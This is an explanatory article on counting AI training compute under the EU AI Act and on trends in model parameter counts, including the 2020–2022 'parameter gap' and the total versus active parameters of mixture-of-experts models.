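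The Commission did not follow all of the study's advice. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates and regulators to use their geometric mean. The geometric mean of two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 is within 18% of each. Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

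The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What counts as training compute

A developer can do the arithmetic perfectly and still get a different total from a regulator, because they may not include the same work.

| Work | Epoch AI's article | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold |
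|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Trial runs | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not discussed | Left out | Left out |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Not discussed | Left out if reusable | Counted, including discarded data |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it from a model's training compute if the data could also be used to train other models, partly because auditors can't easily tell which model generated a dataset. The AI Act's preamble, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

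Counting the compute used to generate training data can make a large difference. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. But if a private model with 200 billion parameters generated all the text, and the developer discarded half of it, the total is higher. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating 20 trillion tokens adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That brings the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the trained model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

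The Commission also leaves out forward passes that a developer repeats to save memory, which an estimate from hardware can easily include by accident.

Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. Here, a model attempts a task many times, and training changes its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The January article's factor of three holds only if every forward pass comes with a backward pass, but generating an attempt takes only forward passes. If the developer trains on every attempt, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, for a total of 8. If the model generates ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains on one, the total is 26 FLOP per parameter for each token trained on. The shortcut gives 6 if applied only to that one attempt, less than a quarter of the true figure, and 60 if applied to all ten, more than twice the true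 figure.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, is an extreme case. It learned by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would include the self-play because the games depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training another model. The Commission's general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, also seems to cover self-play.

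The GPU-time method can estimate compute for reinforcement learning if the developer reports all the GPU hours. But reinforcement learning includes generating text one token at a time, which usually leaves chips idle while data loads from memory, so the utilization rate for ordinary training may be too high for that step.

This mattered less for the language models of 2022, which used most of their compute for pre-training. Erben and colleagues say that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its 2025 reasoning model, R1, after pre-training. Other developers of reasoning models had shared hardly any details. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 but gives no compute figure for either.

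## Growth in model size and the parameter gap

Model sizes grew slowly for more than sixty years and then very fast. Villalobos and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the sizes of 238 models. Each slope below is therefore a growth rate in orders of magnitude a year, and R² is the share of the variation in log size that the date accounts for.

| Period and group | Models | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
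|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018–2022, all models | 129 | 0.9 | 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, under 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022, 70 billion parameters or more | 27 | 0 | no trend | 0.00 |

Model sizes grew about 26% a year before 2018 and eightfold a year afterwards. The early rate was the same in every domain. After 2018, language models and the mixed "other" category grew fastest, vision models grew moderately, and growth in game-playing systems slowed. The fit for the period after 2018 is loose because small notable models kept appearing alongside the huge ones.

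The authors thought two trends might describe model sizes after 2018 better than one. In this account, models under 20 billion parameters mostly continued the old trend, though at five times the old rate, while a separate group of very large models appeared in 2020 and then stopped growing in size. The language models in the large group even seem to shrink over time, but that decline disappears without Switch and GShard, two early mixture-of-experts models with unusually high parameter counts.

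Villalobos and colleagues warned that this reading risks overfitting because it divides a small sample into three groups by date and size. Dividing by size also flattens the trend lines, however fast models are growing. The lower group excludes models above 20 billion parameters, which could raise the end of its line, and the upper group excludes models below 70 billion, which could lower the start of its line. Some of the difference between the slope of 0.9 and the two lower slopes therefore comes from the method.

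### Testing whether the gap is real

The parameter gap is the scarcity of notable models with 20 to 70 billion parameters from 2020 to 2022. Derek Jones was the first to spot it, in a March 2022 post on the Shape of Code blog, *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models*. He plotted the sizes of 106 models and saw a distinct gap between 10 and 100 billion parameters.

The gap was already narrowing. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it was ten times as big as any earlier language model, a gap of one order of magnitude. Google's FLAN reduced the gap to 0.91 orders of magnitude in 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, then lowered the gap's upper edge, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B raised its lower edge, which reduced it to 0.54.

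To find out whether chance could produce a gap this wide, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that log size follows a straight line over time plus random noise:

log(size) = β × year + ε, where ε is normally distributed with variance σ²

They estimated β and σ² from the data, then simulated 238 models with the same dates as the real ones. In each simulation, they recorded the widest gap that had at least ten models on each side. After 10,000 simulations, they put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 10⁻⁵.

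Only language models and the "other" category had reached such sizes, so the authors repeated the test on each. The probability was 0.02 for language models and 0.23 for "other", so chance could easily explain the gap in the second group. The result for language models is more reliable, but one in 50 is much weaker evidence than one in 100,000. It also depends on few models, since only 12 of the 71 language models were above the gap, just over the minimum of ten.

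The 10⁻⁵ figure can't be a direct count, because the smallest nonzero share of 10,000 simulations is 10⁻⁴. It presumably comes from a smooth curve fitted to the simulated gaps, and such curves are least reliable in their tails. If no simulation produced a gap that wide, the simulations alone would show only that the probability is probably below 3 in 10,000.

The simulation also uses a single straight trend line, although the same paper finds a sharp bend in 2018. We can make a rough check without a trend line. The 27 models above the gap span about 1.46 orders of magnitude, from 70 billion to 2 trillion parameters. At that density, a stretch as wide as the gap should contain about ten models, and the chance of finding none is around 1 in 20,000 if the sizes are independent. For the 12 language models, the expected number is 4.5 and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 90. Both chances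 should be a few times higher, because a gap could have opened in several places. This adjustment brings the chance for language models close to the simulated 0.02, so the missing bend probably isn't what makes the gap look unusual.

The assumption that model sizes are independent of each other is more doubtful. Meta's OPT-175B has the same number of parameters as GPT-3, and the research collective BigScience was training a model with 176 billion. When teams copy each other's sizes, models bunch together and wide gaps become more likely than in the simulation.

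Keeping only the largest model from each paper also removed some models from the gap: a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA (from the Korean company Naver), a 62-billion version of PaLM and a 68-billion version of FLAN. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic was the largest in its paper but didn't meet the notability criteria. With all four included, the widest empty stretch would run from 20 to 39 billion parameters, or 0.29 orders of magnitude, about half the original gap. A fair test would also have to add the smaller versions of every other model, which would fill in the rest of the range too. The authors replied that the rule doesn't explain why hardly any paper had its *largest* model in the gap.

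### Five explanations

Jones attributed the gap to hardware. He argued that at a budget of around £100 million, building a supercomputer becomes cheaper than renting cloud machines, and he assumed that purpose-built systems had the memory for bigger models. BigScience used a French supercomputer, and some Chinese teams also used supercomputers. But Villalobos and colleagues found that most models on both sides of the gap were trained on chips that anyone could rent. For example, Google used 1,024 chips of the same type for LaMDA, which is above the gap, and for BigSSL, a speech recognition model below it. This is good evidence that a difference in chips doesn't explain the gap, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary customer could rent thousands of them on a fast network.

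Memory could also create a threshold during training. A GPU must store several numbers for each parameter, including the running averages that the Adam algorithm uses, so a chip with 32 gigabytes can train a model of only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Developers could reach about 20 billion by splitting the model among the 8 or 16 GPUs in one machine. Beyond that, they had to use slower memory outside the GPUs or split the model across machines, which takes specialized engineering and sends data over a slower network. Once a team has done that engineering, larger models train more efficiently, so the team has little reason to stop at 30 billion.

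The authors were confident that this threshold existed but unsure that it was a large enough obstacle to matter. The practitioners they wrote to had not mentioned it as a major factor in choosing a model size. The threshold also explains the gap better for small teams than for large companies. Google had already overcome it and did train a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, though not as its largest model.

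A similar limit applies to inference, when people use the finished model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes 40 gigabytes, which fits on one large GPU of the time, while one with 40 billion would fill all 80 gigabytes of the largest. EleutherAI told the authors that this was one reason it stopped at 20 billion. Splitting a model across GPUs is easier for inference than for training, though, because information flows only forward. Meta's OPT-175B needed 16 GPUs to run, even though Meta wanted to give more people access to large models.

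Unequal access to compute doesn't explain why companies published so few medium-sized models. DeepMind, Microsoft and Google all published notable models below the gap, so they were willing to train small models as well as huge ones. Unequal access would account for a shortage of large models from universities, since a few companies could afford to train them and most academics couldn't.

The remaining explanation is competition with GPT-3. Setting a record in language generation after 2020 required a model of comparable size or a better method, such as the one DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Most models above the gap were notable for such records in English or Chinese. Those below it were more often notable for something else, such as a new algorithm or good results in Arabic or Japanese. These labels came from quick, subjective readings of abstracts.

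The researchers themselves raised one objection, that earlier jumps in model size should have left gaps too. Word2Vec, a 2010s system for representing words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times bigger than earlier language models, and no gap followed. They suggested that the 2020 jump was different because it greatly raised training costs and because scaling laws had become more important.

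The selection criteria might strengthen this effect, since recent models probably entered the dataset mostly by setting records. A model with 40 billion parameters that performed worse than GPT-3 could easily have been left out, as Anthropic's was. Epoch's researchers looked for other missing models and found few, but competition may have both discouraged people from training medium-sized models and kept some that were trained out of the dataset.

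Villalobos and colleagues considered competition the best-supported explanation but couldn't rule out either memory threshold. They thought all three probably contributed, and they were not highly confident that they had found the most important cause.

### Whether the gap closed

The authors expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and models did begin to fill it in that time. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists models including Google's Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) and Gemma 4 31B (April 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026), and IBM's Granite 4.2 30B (August 2026).

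People use these models heavily. *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists 34.1 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 21.2 million for Mixtral. The most popular model between 50 and 100 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, has 21.6 million.

Many of the newer models would still have failed the rule about the largest model in each paper. For instance, *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) uses a dense Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family with 397 billion. Mixtral and the Gemma models are better counterexamples because each was the largest in its release. These few examples show that the range is no longer empty, but only a new simulation could show whether it is as full as we'd expect.

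The new models are also unevenly spread in size. Many have around 30 billion parameters, and none of the ten most downloaded models in either of the report's two relevant size bands has between 47 and 70 billion. This fits the inference explanation fairly well. The weights of Gemma 4 31B, for example, take up about 62 gigabytes, so they fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU with some room to spare.

Villalobos and colleagues also used the competition hypothesis to predict that notable smaller models would stop competing on the same tasks after a sudden jump in size. GPT-4 was a good test, since it reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, by December 2024 Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4. Better training methods had let smaller models catch up in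 less than two years.

### Sizes since 2022

The largest models in the 2022 data had about 2 trillion parameters. Growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year would multiply that by about 4,000 in four years, so the largest model in 2026 would have about 8 quadrillion. As of late July 2026, the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 1.4 times the 2022 maximum.

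"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" reported no growth among the models above the gap and predicted that the overall trend would "catch up" within a few years, presumably by flattening as well. It did not forecast a 4,000-fold increase. For the largest models, fitting separate trends above and below the gap predicted later sizes much better than fitting a single trend, despite the risk of overfitting.

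Leading models may even have shrunk for a while. In December 2024, Ege Erdil estimated for Epoch AI that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, far fewer than GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. He inferred this from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60 and GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second. Using a model of GPU running costs, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, though he said he could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

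His main reason for the reversal was that demand grew after ChatGPT. Companies spent much more on running models, and larger models cost more to run. Under the rule that training compute equals 6 × parameters × tokens, halving the parameters and doubling the training tokens leaves training compute unchanged but halves the arithmetic for each token the model later produces. Companies could also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to match a larger one.

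Based on their scaling laws, Hoffmann and colleagues also recommended smaller models and more data than Kaplan and colleagues had. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small, since they may generate ten tokens of working for each one the user sees. Finally, developers had started to use compute to generate better training data, so they could increase training compute without increasing model size.

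Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that leading models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years, until about 2028.

The first forecast is hard to check because the developers haven't published their models' sizes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates these sizes from how many obscure facts a model knows, on the theory that each stored fact takes up parameters. Among 93 open models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The 90% intervals for the size estimates extend about 3.2-fold in either direction.

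By this method, Grok-3, GPT-4.1 and o3, all from the first half of 2025, have 2.1 to 2.2 trillion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 3 trillion. The same curve gives only about 630 billion for GPT-4 and 390 billion for GPT-4o. Compared by the same method, the 2025 models look at least three times as big as GPT-4, which supports Erdil's forecast. GPT-4o does look smaller than GPT-4, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of nine.

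All these estimates are fragile. The curve gives an estimate of 490 billion parameters for an NVIDIA model that has 70 billion. The first version of Li's paper estimated 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even the top of that interval is less than eight times the 2022 maximum.

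*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) gives only lower bounds, such as 217 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and more than 400 billion for the main Google and Anthropic models. These bounds are compatible with Li's figures but too low to test them.

### Total and active parameters

Open models give firmer evidence, but the best-known ones are now mixtures of experts, so each has two parameter counts, total and active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both for the company's own models, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives both for Kimi K3. Franzen (2026) gives both for Mistral Large 4 in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral published that model's weights in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

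| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |

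The three 2026 models have 6 to 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but fewer active parameters. Two have active parameter counts inside the old parameter gap. The July paper counted total parameters, but it excluded mixture-of-experts models when comparing size with training compute because they scale so differently.

Active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes, both in training and in use. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, and they also seem to be a better guide to how well it recalls facts. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores on obscure facts, compared with 41% for active parameters.

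Neither the total nor the active parameter count is a reliable guide to overall ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, of which 8 or 16 billion are active for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model roughly matched V4-Pro, which has about three times as many total parameters and at least three times as many active ones.
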